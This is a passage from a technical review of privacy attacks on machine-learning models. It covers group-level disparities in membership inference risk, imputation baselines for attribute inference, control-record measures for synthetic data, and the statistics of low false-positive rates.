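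They do not address the finite-pool bias described earlier. If that bias halved the variance of a record's confidence, an AUC of 0.95 would correspond to about 0.88 for new datasets from the same population. This simple correction would change the number of patients above 0.95 but not the order of the records, so the same groups would appear among the most exposed.

In a separate demonstration, an attack on two publicly available X-ray models reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 using only one existing model as a shadow model. However, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so part of this success may come from differences between the hospitals' images. Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker would also encounter such differences, but that does not make them leakage.

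### Groups among the most exposed records

To compare groups, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in each dataset and compared each group's share of them with its share of the whole dataset. These are some of the differences:

| Dataset | Group | Difference from its share of the dataset | Share of the group's records in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Black patients | +31% | 1.31% |
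| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients insured by Medicaid | +126% | 2.26% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with cancer | +18% | 1.18% |
| EMBED | Findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| EMBED | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |

The last column follows from the one before it, since a group with no excess would have 1% of its records in the top 1%. An excess of 31% therefore does not mean that an attack identifies 31% more Black patients. Nor does it measure the group's average risk. Knolle and colleagues deliberately did not compare average risks because they consider averages unsuitable. To judge how exposed the records in the top 1% are, a reader also needs their AUCs.

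They tested the differences with a chi-squared test. If O is the number of a group's records in the top 1% and E is the number expected from its share of the dataset, the group's Pearson residual is

(O − E)/√E

and the test statistic is the sum of the squared residuals over all groups. For example, if the top 1% contains 4,000 records and a group makes up 20% of the dataset, E is 800. An excess of 31% makes O 1,048 and the residual 8.8. The remaining 80% of the dataset has a residual of −4.4, so the statistic is about 96, far beyond what chance would produce. Knolle and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons in each dataset with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each p-value by that number. Five of the six comparisons in MIMIC-IV-ED remained significant.

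The test assumes that records are independent, but records from the same patient are not. If the 4,000 records came from 400 patients with ten nearly identical images each, the statistic would fall from 96 to 9.6, which is still significant but much less so. The problem is probably small in MIMIC-IV-ED, with about two records per patient, and larger in EMBED, with about 18. Counting patients instead of records, or repeatedly shuffling the group labels between patients rather than records, would avoid the problem.

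Using 200 models was a good choice for this purpose. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records LiRA flags at an extremely strict threshold change considerably from run to run, although its overall ranking is more stable. The records flagged in a single run are therefore weak evidence about which groups are at higher risk.

Large excesses occurred mostly in groups that contributed less than 20% of a dataset's records, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with excess, so size evidently doesn't fully explain the excess.

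### Size, label frequency and accuracy

Earlier researchers had studied these explanations on simpler data. Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues (2019), in *Disparate Vulnerability*, warned that an attack can look no better than guessing overall and still succeed against some groups, and *Privacy for All* (2020) proposed a formal measure of the disparity. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, later defined a group's vulnerability as the attack's advantage on that group's records, and the disparity between two groups as the difference:

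disparity = (TPR − FPR in group A) − (TPR − FPR in group B)

They proved that the best possible attacker who knows each record's group has an advantage equal to the total variation distance between the distributions of the outputs the attacker sees for the group's members and for its non-members. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The group's size and the model's accuracy on it can therefore affect the risk only by changing this distance.

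Small groups often have a larger difference. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation in which a record's effect on its own prediction is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training records from its group. A record in a group of 100 would then have ten times the effect of a similar record in a group of 1,000. The argument assumes that the model learns about each group mostly from that group's own records and that the groups are otherwise alike.

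Kulynych and colleagues' results on US census data show how much else matters. They trained 200 small neural networks to predict income and attacked them with each group's average training loss as the threshold:

| Group in the dataset | Records | Test accuracy | Training accuracy minus test accuracy | Attack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,903 | 83.4% | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
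| Black | 4,228 | 90.4% | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 5.8 points |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 435 | 90.3% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Other | 353 | 88.8% | 4.9 points | 3.3 points |

The gap between training and test accuracy within each group comes closest to explaining the differences in risk. Group size doesn't explain them, because the most exposed group was three times as large as the American Indian group, whose risk did not differ significantly from that of White people. Test accuracy doesn't explain them either, because the model was less accurate for White people than for the "Other" group but leaked less about White people.

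Label frequency can also explain differences in exposure between groups. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) found that automobiles were less exposed than the average class when all classes were equally common, and became more exposed as their share of the data shrank. If a rare label is more common in one demographic group, that group will look more exposed even if people with the same label are equally exposed in every group.

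A study of fairness by Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, allows the two effects to be separated. They trained decision trees on law school records and measured the attack's balanced accuracy by race and label:

| Group | Share of data | Test accuracy | Attack's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white, unfavourable label | 2.3% | 28.6% | 72.6% |
| White, unfavourable label | 2.7% | 10.8% | 71.1% |
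| Non-white, favourable label | 13.5% | 92.2% | 54.1% |
| White, favourable label | 81.5% | 98.6% | 51.0% |

The label affects the attack's accuracy far more than race does. Averaged over labels, the attack's balanced accuracy is 56.8% for non-white people and 51.6% for white people, a difference of 5.1 points before rounding. But 14.6% of non-white people have the unfavourable label, compared with 3.2% of white people. If both groups had the white group's mix of labels, the difference would be 3.0 points, so about two fifths of the disparity comes from label frequency. The non-white group is still at higher risk, but to reduce that risk, a developer would need to address the rare unfavourable label as well as the representation of non-white people.

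The same calculation would be useful for the emergency patients, because Knolle and colleagues compared one characteristic at a time. Medicaid patients may also differ from others in age or in how often the hospital admits them, and admission is the outcome the model predicts. Knolle and colleagues warn that differences in breast density probably distort the race comparison in EMBED.

### How a shared threshold hides a group

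In an invented example, an attack on a model is tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, of whom 10% belong to a minority. The attack's score is the model's transformed confidence, with a standard deviation of 1 in every set. In the majority, members average 4.2 and non-members 4.0. In the minority, members average 2.5 and non-members 0, because the model predicts this group poorly unless it has trained on the person.

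| Threshold | Majority: members found | Majority: false positives | Minority: members found | Minority: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, pooled FPR of 1% | 166 of 9,000 | 100 of 9,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| One per group, FPR of 1% in each | 151 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 569 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |

At the shared threshold of 6.3, an evaluator would report a TPR of 1.7% for the minority and conclude that the group was safe. With a threshold of 2.3 for the minority, the attack finds 57% of its members at the same FPR of 1%. An attacker who knows which group each person belongs to can set this separate threshold, and this information is often part of the record.

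Chang and Shokri observed the effect on artificial data. For the smallest group, the attack's balanced accuracy was 52.9% with a shared loss threshold and 61.8% with a separate threshold for each group. For the other three groups, the two accuracies differed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

LiRA would not miss the minority in this way, but applying a single threshold to its likelihood ratios can give groups very different FPRs. The rescaled scores described earlier largely avoid this difference.

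Group thresholds overstate an attack's success if the evaluator fits them to the same records used to measure it. Kulynych and colleagues showed this with a model that ignored its training data and so could not leak it. The best-fitting thresholds still gave an apparent advantage of 4 points in a group of 50 records, and the error was larger in smaller groups. The same error affected the preliminary version of their study.

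The error can be larger than this. If a group has 25 members and 25 non-members, all with different losses, the best threshold gives an average balanced accuracy of 58% by luck alone. Chang and Shokri's smallest group was about this size, so some of its 61.8% may be an artefact. Some of the leakage was real, since in one set of models the training accuracy for this group was six points above the test accuracy, compared with less than one point for every other group. Kulynych and colleagues also note that the error should largely cancel out in Chang and Shokri's main comparison, between ordinary models and models trained to be fair.

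### Building a group-wise test

A sound group-wise test requires several decisions before the evaluator sees any scores:

1. Choose the groups and the comparisons. If label frequencies differ between groups, also plan to compare people with the same label.
2. Within each group, toss a coin for each patient to decide whether all of that patient's records go into training. In small groups, it is better to assign exactly half the patients at random, so that chance cannot leave too few members or non-members.
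3. Run a blind baseline in each group, since a pooled one can miss a difference confined to a small group.
4. Choose an FPR that the smallest group can support.
5. Set the thresholds on some records or models and measure the rates on others. Report the TPR and FPR in each group, both for a shared threshold and for group thresholds.
6. Test the differences and correct for the number of comparisons.

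Members and non-members must come from the same group. In the example above, the minority's AUC is 0.96 when its members are compared with its own non-members. It would be 0.14 if they were compared with the majority's non-members, who have higher scores than the minority's members. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) compares this to DNA evidence, where the probability of an accidental match must account for genetic variants being more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Papers should state precisely which group the non-members come from. Suleymanov and colleagues define a group's true negative rate on its own test records in one formula, but another formula could be read as using records from outside the group.

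The number of non-members in a group limits how low an FPR the evaluator can measure. With 50 non-members and one model, a single false positive gives an FPR of 2%, so the evaluator cannot observe a rate between 0 and 2%. The evaluator needs 10,000 non-member trials to expect ten false positives at an FPR of 0.1%. Testing the same 50 records on several models adds trials but provides little information about other people in the group. If a group is too small to measure a low FPR, the evaluator can report its AUC or its TPR at a higher FPR, with a confidence interval.

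Comparing every pair of groups raises the risk of false alarms, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups have ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Kulynych and colleagues first test for any difference among the groups, using an analysis of variance that accounts for every group being measured on the same models. If they find one, they compare pairs with paired t-tests and limit the expected share of findings that are false. The Bonferroni method is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false finding.

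The test is also worth repeating with a second attack. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* found that different attacks detect different members, so a group may look safe only because the first attack is poor at detecting its members.

### Defences can shift the risk between groups

An evaluator should repeat the group-wise test after adding a defence or changing the training method. When Chang and Shokri forced their law school models to have similar error rates for both races, the attack's balanced accuracy for white people with the unfavourable label rose from 71.1% to 81.8%. The model's training accuracy for this group rose by about 11 points, but its test accuracy rose by only one, which suggests the model met the fairness requirement largely by memorising. Other fairness methods can have the opposite effect, and Suleymanov and colleagues found no method that consistently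 raised or lowered the risk.

Differential privacy sets the same limit on the attack's advantage for every group, but it has to protect all of a patient's records together. Knolle and colleagues protected individual records, and at ε = 1 the attack's AUC for some patients exceeded the limit for a single record. This does not violate the guarantee, because with δ = 0 a patient with five records is protected only at 5ε.

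The loss of accuracy can also be unequal. Suleymanov and colleagues trained differentially private random forests on bank marketing data, and one attack's balanced accuracy fell to within two points of 50% in all four groups, defined by age and label. The model's accuracy improved for both age groups among customers with the common label. Among those with the rare label, it fell by 55 points for younger customers and 43 points for older ones, to below 5% in both cases. The defence would look excellent in a paper that reported only attack success, and acceptable in one that added overall accuracy, even though the model misses almost all customers with the rare label.

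## Attribute inference and the imputation baseline

An attribute inference attack can be very accurate without revealing anything about the people in the training data. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attacker who uses an anonymised table of professions to guess the sex of construction workers. If 98% of construction workers are men, guessing "male" every time is 98% accurate, and it works just as well for construction workers who are not in the table. An evaluator therefore has to separate what a model reveals about people because it trained on their records from what anyone could infer from population patterns.

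### Two differences

Statisticians routinely fill in missing survey answers from the answers a person did give, which they call imputation. The imputation baseline is a guess at the hidden field made in this way, from the other fields and population data but without the model. It gives one of two useful differences:

gain over imputation = attack's success on members − imputation's success on members

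training leakage = attack's success on members − attack's success on non-members

"Success" can be accuracy, precision or any other measure. The gain over imputation includes everything the attacker learns from the model, even population patterns they didn't already know. An attacker with poor population data therefore gains more from the same model.

Training leakage excludes population patterns, which is why Yeom and colleagues used it to score their genotype attack. They argued that an alternative definition doesn't isolate the risk to people in the training data. They also proved that training leakage implies membership leakage. An attacker who knows a whole record can hide one field, run the attribute attack, and guess "member" if the attack recovers the field. The TPR is then the attribute attack's success rate on members and the FPR is its success rate on non-members, so the membership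 advantage equals the training leakage. Differential privacy therefore limits training leakage too, but not the gain over imputation.

### A condition that one person in ten has

Suppose that 10% of the records in a medical dataset show a certain condition, and an attack guesses whether it is present. The (invented) accuracies are:

| Guess | Accuracy | Source of the improvement over the row above |
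|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 90.0% | |
| Imputation | 90.5% | The person's other fields |
| Attack on non-members | 91.0% | Population patterns the attacker learned from the model |
| Attack on members | 92.0% | Training on the person's own record |

The gain over imputation is 1.5 percentage points, and training leakage is 1 point. The attack is right about 9,200 of 10,000 members, but training on their records accounts for only about 100 of those correct guesses. A paper that reported only the 92% accuracy would make the leak look far larger than it is.

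Accuracy can also make a leak look too small, because it gives a correct "absent" the same weight as a correct "present". Precision on the rare value (the share of "present" guesses that are correct) and recall (the share of people with the condition whom the attack finds) are more informative here. Both of these cases fit the accuracies above:

| Guess | Case A: precision | Case A: recall | Case B: precision | Case B: recall |
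|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 56% | 25% | 57% | 20% |
| Attack on non-members | 60% | 30% | 67% | 20% |
| Attack on members | 67% | 40% | 100% | 20% |

In case A, training on the records exposes another 100 of the 1,000 members who have the condition. In case B, it exposes no additional people, but every "present" guess about a member is now correct, whereas a third of those about non-members are wrong. Both are more serious than a one-point rise in accuracy suggests. (With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members instead of 10,000 of each, the one-point difference would be smaller than its standard error.)

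### Attacks compared with imputation

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much published attacks add to imputation. They built two datasets and trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and its model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has about 1.7 million US census records, and its model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year.

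When the hidden field was a patient's ethnicity, imputation was 72% accurate, the same as always guessing the more common value. One attack tries each possible value and keeps the one that makes the model most confident in the patient's true procedure. It was only 64% accurate. Weighting the model's confidence by the imputer's probabilities raised accuracy to 74%, so most of the success came from imputation.

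They then set a task closer to what an attacker might want. From 10,000 training records, the attacker picks the 100 most likely to have a particular value. The value was Hispanic ethnicity in Texas-100X (28% of records) and Asian race in Census19 (6%). The attacker knows all the other fields and has 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records of other people from the same population.

The black-box attack uses the model's confidence when the sensitive value is filled in. The white-box attack, which was new, looks inside the network. It uses the attacker's own records to find the ten neurons whose activity is most correlated with the sensitive value, and scores each target by a weighted average of their activity. This table gives the share of the 100 picks that were correct:

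| Method | Texas, 5,000 records | Texas, 500 | Texas, 50 | Census, 5,000 records | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Black-box | 28% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Black-box with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| White-box | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| White-box with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

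The black-box attack alone did no better than picking at random, and it added little to imputation. When the attacker had 5,000 records, the white-box attack didn't clearly beat imputation. When the attacker had fewer, it did much better than imputation, because the attacker could use patterns that the network had learned from 50,000 people.

Some of these gains are probably due to a weak imputer. With 50 Texas records, imputation did worse than random picking, and on the census data it did worse with 500 records than with 50. Jayaraman and Evans used a neural network as the imputer, and a simpler method might have worked better with so little data. When the attacker has 50 Texas records, the combined white-box attack beats imputation by 26 points and random picking by 22.

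### Records for which the model added information

Jayaraman and Evans also looked for records that only the white-box attack identified when the attacker had 5,000 other records. They selected targets to which the imputer gave a probability below 30% but the white-box attack gave a score above 90%. In Texas-100X, about 39 of the roughly 76 records selected per run belonged to Hispanic patients, so a guess of "Hispanic" was wrong about half the time. In Census19, about three out of four selected records belonged to Asian people. In both datasets, the model clearly added information about these people.

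To test whether this information came from the patients' own records, they removed the 39 or so records and retrained the model. About 23 of the patients remained exposed, and about 11 others became exposed. The attack therefore used mostly population information. The remaining 15 or so may have been exposed by their own records, or they may have dropped out because any retraining changes the network somewhat. Retraining without removing any records would have helped separate these explanations.

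Differential privacy with ε = 1 did not clearly change the white-box attack's success. With 5,000 records, the attack alone was right for 49% of its picks among Texas members and 48% among non-members, so training leakage was about one percentage point. An attacker with 50 records still gained 22 points over imputation. Differential privacy itself limits the difference between members and non-members, so comparing them here gives little evidence about ordinary models. The removal experiment gives better evidence about those.

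Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that averaging over all records hides groups for which the attacks work well. They built 19 training sets from each of the same two data sources, varying the correlation between the sensitive field and the model's output. Black-box attacks generally improved as the correlation strengthened. Imputation did not improve in the same way, because the attacker's own data still had the original, weaker correlation. An attacker without such data can still find the most exposed groups by changing the sensitive field in queries and checking which groups show the largest changes in the model's confidence.

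This is a good reason to report results by group and to test imputers whose data differ from the training data. But it doesn't overturn the finding that most of the leakage concerns the population. A model trained on people with an unusually strong correlation reveals that correlation, and the correlation would also help an attacker guess the hidden field of similar people outside the training set.

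### How strong should the baseline be?

A weak baseline makes population patterns look like leakage. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. According to Francis and Wagner, the attack was 22% better than a baseline that used only the frequency of each value in the hidden field, but only 3% better than the same attack on patients outside the training data.

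The US Census Bureau had a similar problem when it tested how well an attacker could infer people's race and ethnicity from its 2010 statistics. The Bureau's attack had a precision of 75% and covered 85% of people. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, got the same precision for 98% of people by guessing that everyone belonged to the majority group of their census block. This baseline is questionable in very small blocks, because the majority depends partly on the target's own record, or entirely on it if the target is the only resident. The Bureau later focused on people outside their block's majority and found that it could identify the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population with 95% precision.

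The baseline also has to use methods as good as the attack's. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) points out that a standard imputation program, fitted to a released table, is essentially the same as one of the attacks it studies, so any improvement in imputation also improves the attack. If the evaluator uses the better method only for the attack, the improvement will look like leakage.

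### Control records and synthetic data

Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, measure what synthetic data reveal about the real records behind them as follows:

1. Split the real records at random, train the generator on one part, and keep the other part as control records.
2. Use the synthetic data to guess the hidden field of some training records.
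3. Run the same attack on the control records.
4. Also make random guesses. If the attack does no better than these, discard the result, because a failed attack is not evidence of safety.
5. Calculate the risk from the success rates on the training and control records:

risk = (training success − control success) / (1 − control success)

The numerator is the training leakage, and the denominator is the most it could be. If the attack is right for 90% of training records and 80% of control records, the risk is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. For the medical example, it is 1/9, or 11%. Dividing makes a rise from 75% on control records to 95% on training records count for more than a rise from 10% to 30%, which seems reasonable. But it also turns a rise from 99% to 99.9% into a risk of 90%, so readers need both success rates to interpret the result.

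Two recent papers make similar comparisons. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) compares attacks on synthetic data with a baseline trained on separate real records that the attacker never sees. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) keeps the target records the same and compares the target model with one that has the same configuration but was trained on other data, an approach described earlier for membership inference.

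Francis and Wagner propose two larger changes. They let the attacker abstain, and they replace the attack on control records with the best available predictor, trained on the original data without the target. An attack that is 60% accurate over everyone might be certain about 1% of people. To compare these results, they combine precision P with the share of people R about whom the attacker makes a guess (which they call recall):

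score = P × (1 − (log R / log 0.0001)³)

The attack scores 0.60 when it must guess about everyone and 0.875 when it guesses only about the 1%. Against a baseline score of 0.55, these scores give normalised risks of 11% and 72%. The paper treats a normalised risk below 50% as safe, so only the first result would count as safe.

They ran 8,883 attacks on nine datasets in which they had swapped 20% of the values between records. About 25% of the attacks looked safe under the older approach but risky under theirs, and about 1.5% showed the reverse. Much of the difference came from letting the attacker abstain. When they swapped 80% of the values, both approaches rated every attack as safe. One has to accept the new score and its threshold to conclude from the 25% that the older approach was wrong.

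Letting the attacker abstain is a clear improvement, but the new baseline doesn't measure the risk of taking part in the dataset. Suppose an attack on a released table is right for 80% of members and 70% of non-members, while the best predictor trained on the original data is right for 85%. Francis and Wagner's method would show no loss of privacy, because population patterns alone allow better guesses than the attack makes. But joining the dataset still raises the chance that the attack is right about a person from 70% to 80%. An evaluator who wants to measure that risk should keep the control records.

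As in membership tests, related records should stay on the same side of the split. If two people share a bank account and only one of them is a control, an attacker may guess the control's hidden field from the other person's record, which raises the control success rate and hides some of the leakage.

### A shared disease mistaken for membership

Evaluators of membership inference can confuse group information with individual leakage in the same way. Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge (2026), in *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics*, studied attacks on medical studies that publish only averages and standard deviations. Their data were blood levels of 466 microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes, from 1,049 people, each with one of 19 diseases or none. The attacker has a person's measurements and checks whether they fit the study's published figures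 better than they fit the general population's.

If everyone in the study has the same disease, the attack may detect the disease instead of the person's contribution to the averages. To measure this effect, Berrang and colleagues compared each group of patients with randomly chosen groups of the same size. For 124 patients with Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.72 for random groups. Over all 19 diseases, the AUC was an average of 0.096 higher for patients than for random groups, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 27.8 percentage points higher.

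They also derived a lower limit on the error rate of any such attack:

error ≥ ½ × (1 − √(m/4 × ln(n/(n − 1)) + ¼ × Σ δ²/σ²))

Here m is the number of measurements per person and n is the number of people in the study. For each measurement, δ is how much the disease shifts the average, and σ is the standard deviation. The term with n comes from the person's own contribution and shrinks as the study grows, while the sum comes from the disease and does not shrink. For the 65 prostate cancer patients, the individual term is about 1.8 and the disease term is 7.6. The limit is then below zero and rules nothing out, but the comparison shows how strong the disease signal can be.

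In the most direct test, Berrang and colleagues left 16 of the 65 prostate cancer patients out of both the study and the comparison population. These patients' scores clustered with those of the study's members, so an attacker would often call them members. Berrang and colleagues conclude that the attacks cannot distinguish members from outsiders with the same disease.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Random groups have no disease in common, so their AUC of 0.72 or more must come from individual contributions. A threshold chosen using other prostate cancer patients might still pick up some of this signal. But the signal is fragile. In another dataset, where everyone had lung cancer and disease status therefore could not reveal membership, the AUC was only 0.56 when the attacker had a blood sample taken later than the one in the study.

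The comparison population caused the problem because it had fewer people with the disease than the members did. This is the distribution shift discussed earlier, and the remedy is to use non-members with the same disease.

### Is inference about non-members a privacy harm?

If an attacker correctly infers that someone is a cancer patient, that person may not care whether they were in the study. Researchers disagree about whether such an inference violates privacy when it comes only from population patterns.

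Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that inferring something about a person from general statistical knowledge does not violate their privacy. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a certain man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, and some of them were finished before he was born. If such inferences were violations, most research on people would be a privacy attack. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, object for the same reason to comparing what an attacker believes before and after a data release, since this counts all new general knowledge as a violation.

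Bun and colleagues responded to a paper that used census data to predict the ethnicity of 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the older data, which the paper presented as evidence of weak protection. Bun and colleagues saw this as a success, because differential privacy is meant to preserve such patterns while hiding each person's answers. The prediction also depends only on a person's name and address, so it can change when they move.

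European data protection law defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Francis and Wagner argue from this definition that a dataset without a person's record cannot violate that person's privacy, provided that the record is independent of those in the dataset.

Jayaraman and Evans disagree. They accept that releasing a model adds no risk if the population patterns are already public and the attacker could make the same inference by imputation, but many patterns are not public. A hospital's model may let an insurer guess a diagnosis it could not have guessed before, and the harm is the same whether or not the patient's record was in the training data. Patients cannot protect themselves by refusing to take part, so only the hospital can prevent the harm, by restricting access to the model or limiting what it reveals. Berrang and colleagues also consider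 it a privacy concern if an attack reveals that someone belongs to a disease group.

The smoking argument is a convincing reason not to blame a study for every conclusion people draw from it. It is weaker for a private model that reveals a sensitive pattern mainly to people who would misuse it, since the public gains little in return. The harm is just as large if it isn't classed as a privacy violation, but the distinction affects the remedy, because differential privacy wasn't designed to prevent this harm. Someone deciding whether to contribute a record needs to know the training leakage, while an organisation deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the gain over imputation, measured for attackers with realistic amounts of population data.

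## Sampling error and repeatability at low false positive rates

Measuring the TPR at a very low FPR shows whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence, but it leaves very few errors to count. Each CIFAR-10 model that Jebreel and Sánchez attacked had about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives, which in practice means none.

An evaluator who sees no false positives among 25,000 independent non-members can be 95% confident only that the true FPR is below 0.012%, which is twelve times the stated rate of 0.001%. If the true FPR is p, the probability of seeing no false positives among n independent non-members is (1 − p)^n. With 25,000 non-members, this is 78% for an FPR of 0.001% and still 5% for an FPR of 0.012%. The 95% limit is approximately 3/n. The same limit holds if the evaluator places the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member,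 in which case the true FPR is about 0.004% on average.

When an evaluator counts k false positives, with k above zero, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives a range for the true FPR. If the true FPR were at the lower end of the 95% interval, a test would produce k or more false positives only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a test would produce k or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 25 false positives among 25,000 non-members, the measured FPR is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.065% to 0.148%.

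The table shows how many non-members an evaluator needs for three target rates:

| Target FPR | To expect one false positive | To show that the FPR is below the target, if there are no false positives | To expect ten false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 299,572 | 1,000,000 |

Even ten false positives give only a rough estimate of the FPR, with an interval from about half to nearly twice the measured rate. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), which tests attacks on fine-tuned language models, reports that its four test sets allow about 79, 28, 15 and 5 false positives at an FPR of 0.1%. It warns readers not to give much weight to small differences between attacks at that rate. With five false positives among 5,000 non-members, the true FPR could be from 0.03% to 0.23%.

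The TPR is uncertain too, mainly because the threshold depends on so few non-members. On the original CIFAR-10 models, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.001% was about 4% on average. Its standard deviation between targets was 1.06 percentage points when each target's own non-members determined the threshold, but 0.16 points when the threshold came from the other models. The second figure is close to the 0.12 points expected from sampling 25,000 members, so most of the variation in the first case came from chance differences in the highest non-member score.

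### What to resample

Pooling scores from many models increases the expected number of false positives, but the exact interval assumes independent scores, and scores from the same model are not independent. With 256 models and 25,000 non-members each, there are 6.4 million non-member scores, enough for 64 expected false positives at an FPR of 0.001%. However, if a model is unusually confident, many of its non-members cross the threshold together.

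The regularised CIFAR-10 models had an average FPR of 0.033% with shadow-model thresholds, and the standard deviation across models was 0.466%. If all 6.4 million scores were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.0007%. Treating each of the 256 models as one observation gives 0.466%/√256, or 0.029%, which is 40 times as large and nearly as large as the average.

One record's scores on many models aren't fully independent either, because the training sets usually overlap and each model may serve as the target once and as a shadow model for all the others. An interval computed from these scores applies to new models trained on that pool, and is weak evidence about other records.

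A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much it varies. What to draw depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| This model leaks a certain amount about its training data | Records, keeping all records of one patient together |
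| This training method leaks a certain amount | Whole training runs, and records within them |
| This record is exposed under this training method | Training runs, with the record fixed |
| One attack is better than another | The same records and runs for both attacks, with an interval for the difference |

If the evaluator sets the threshold on the test data, each bootstrap resample needs a new threshold. Otherwise the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the threshold. The bootstrap also fails when there are no false positives, because every resample will have none either, so the exact interval is better in that case.

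Many papers on language models resample only records. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark with models of up to 32 billion parameters, fixes one random seed and bootstraps the evaluation set. It notes that none of the works it compares report results for several seeds, because of the cost. Resampling only records is reasonable for a claim about particular finished models, but the resulting intervals can be far too narrow for a claim about how such models leak in general.

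*What Hard Tokens Reveal* tests repeatability directly by fine-tuning a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on clinical notes three times, with the same members, non-members and training settings but a different seed each time. The paper's own attack counts how often fine-tuning raised the probability of the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. The ratio attack divides the model's loss by that of a reference model.

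| Attack | AUC, seed 42 | AUC, seed 7 | AUC, seed 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-token attack | 0.884 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| Ratio attack | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| Loss attack | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.742 |

Bootstrapping the records gave a standard error of about 0.002 for the hard-token attack's AUC, but changing the seed moved that AUC by 0.056. With only three runs, a 95% interval for the average AUC over seeds would run from about 0.77 to 0.93. The comparison between attacks is much more certain, because a seed that raises one attack's AUC also raises the others'. The hard-token attack's lead over the ratio attack was between 0.016 and 0.021 in all three runs, which gives an interval of roughly 0.013 to 0.025 for the average lead.

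Hayes and colleagues repeated one of their LiRA experiments 16 times for each model size, each time with a new target and 128 new shadow models. The TPR varied more between runs at lower FPRs and for larger models.

### Choosing on the data that gets reported

Evaluators often use the test data to make choices that improve the result. *DIME* (2026), which presents an attack on image generators, defines its attack success rate as the best balanced accuracy over all thresholds on the labelled test set. An attack that guesses at random averages 51.4% on this measure with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and 54.2% with 100 of each, so the bias is small except on small test sets.

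It is much larger at a low FPR, especially if the evaluator also tries several versions of an attack. Suppose an attack gives every record a random score, and the evaluator picks the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 0.1%. With 1,000 non-members, one false positive is allowed, so the attack "finds" every member that scores above the second-highest non-member. There are two such members on average. If the evaluator tries 20 useless attacks with independent scores and reports the best, the expected number rises to about seven:

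| Members and non-members, each | Average TPR of one useless attack | Average TPR of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% |

A paper with the smallest test set could report that its attack finds seven times as many members as guessing would. Real variants of one attack have correlated scores, which reduces the inflation, but researchers may try far more than 20 settings.

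Reporting only the best seed has a similar effect. In the clinical notes experiment in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, the best AUC from three seeds was 0.884 and the average was 0.846. The main results use the best seed, 42. This was the default in the training script, and the appendix reports all three seeds, so there is no sign that anyone picked it for its result. But someone who reads only the main results would still overestimate the leakage.

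Making these choices on separate data avoids the problem. *OLMo-Detect*, for example, tunes attack settings on a development set, and Zhao and colleagues set aside non-members for calibrating thresholds. It is better to treat seeds as repetitions and report the average and spread across all of them.

### Different runs flag different records

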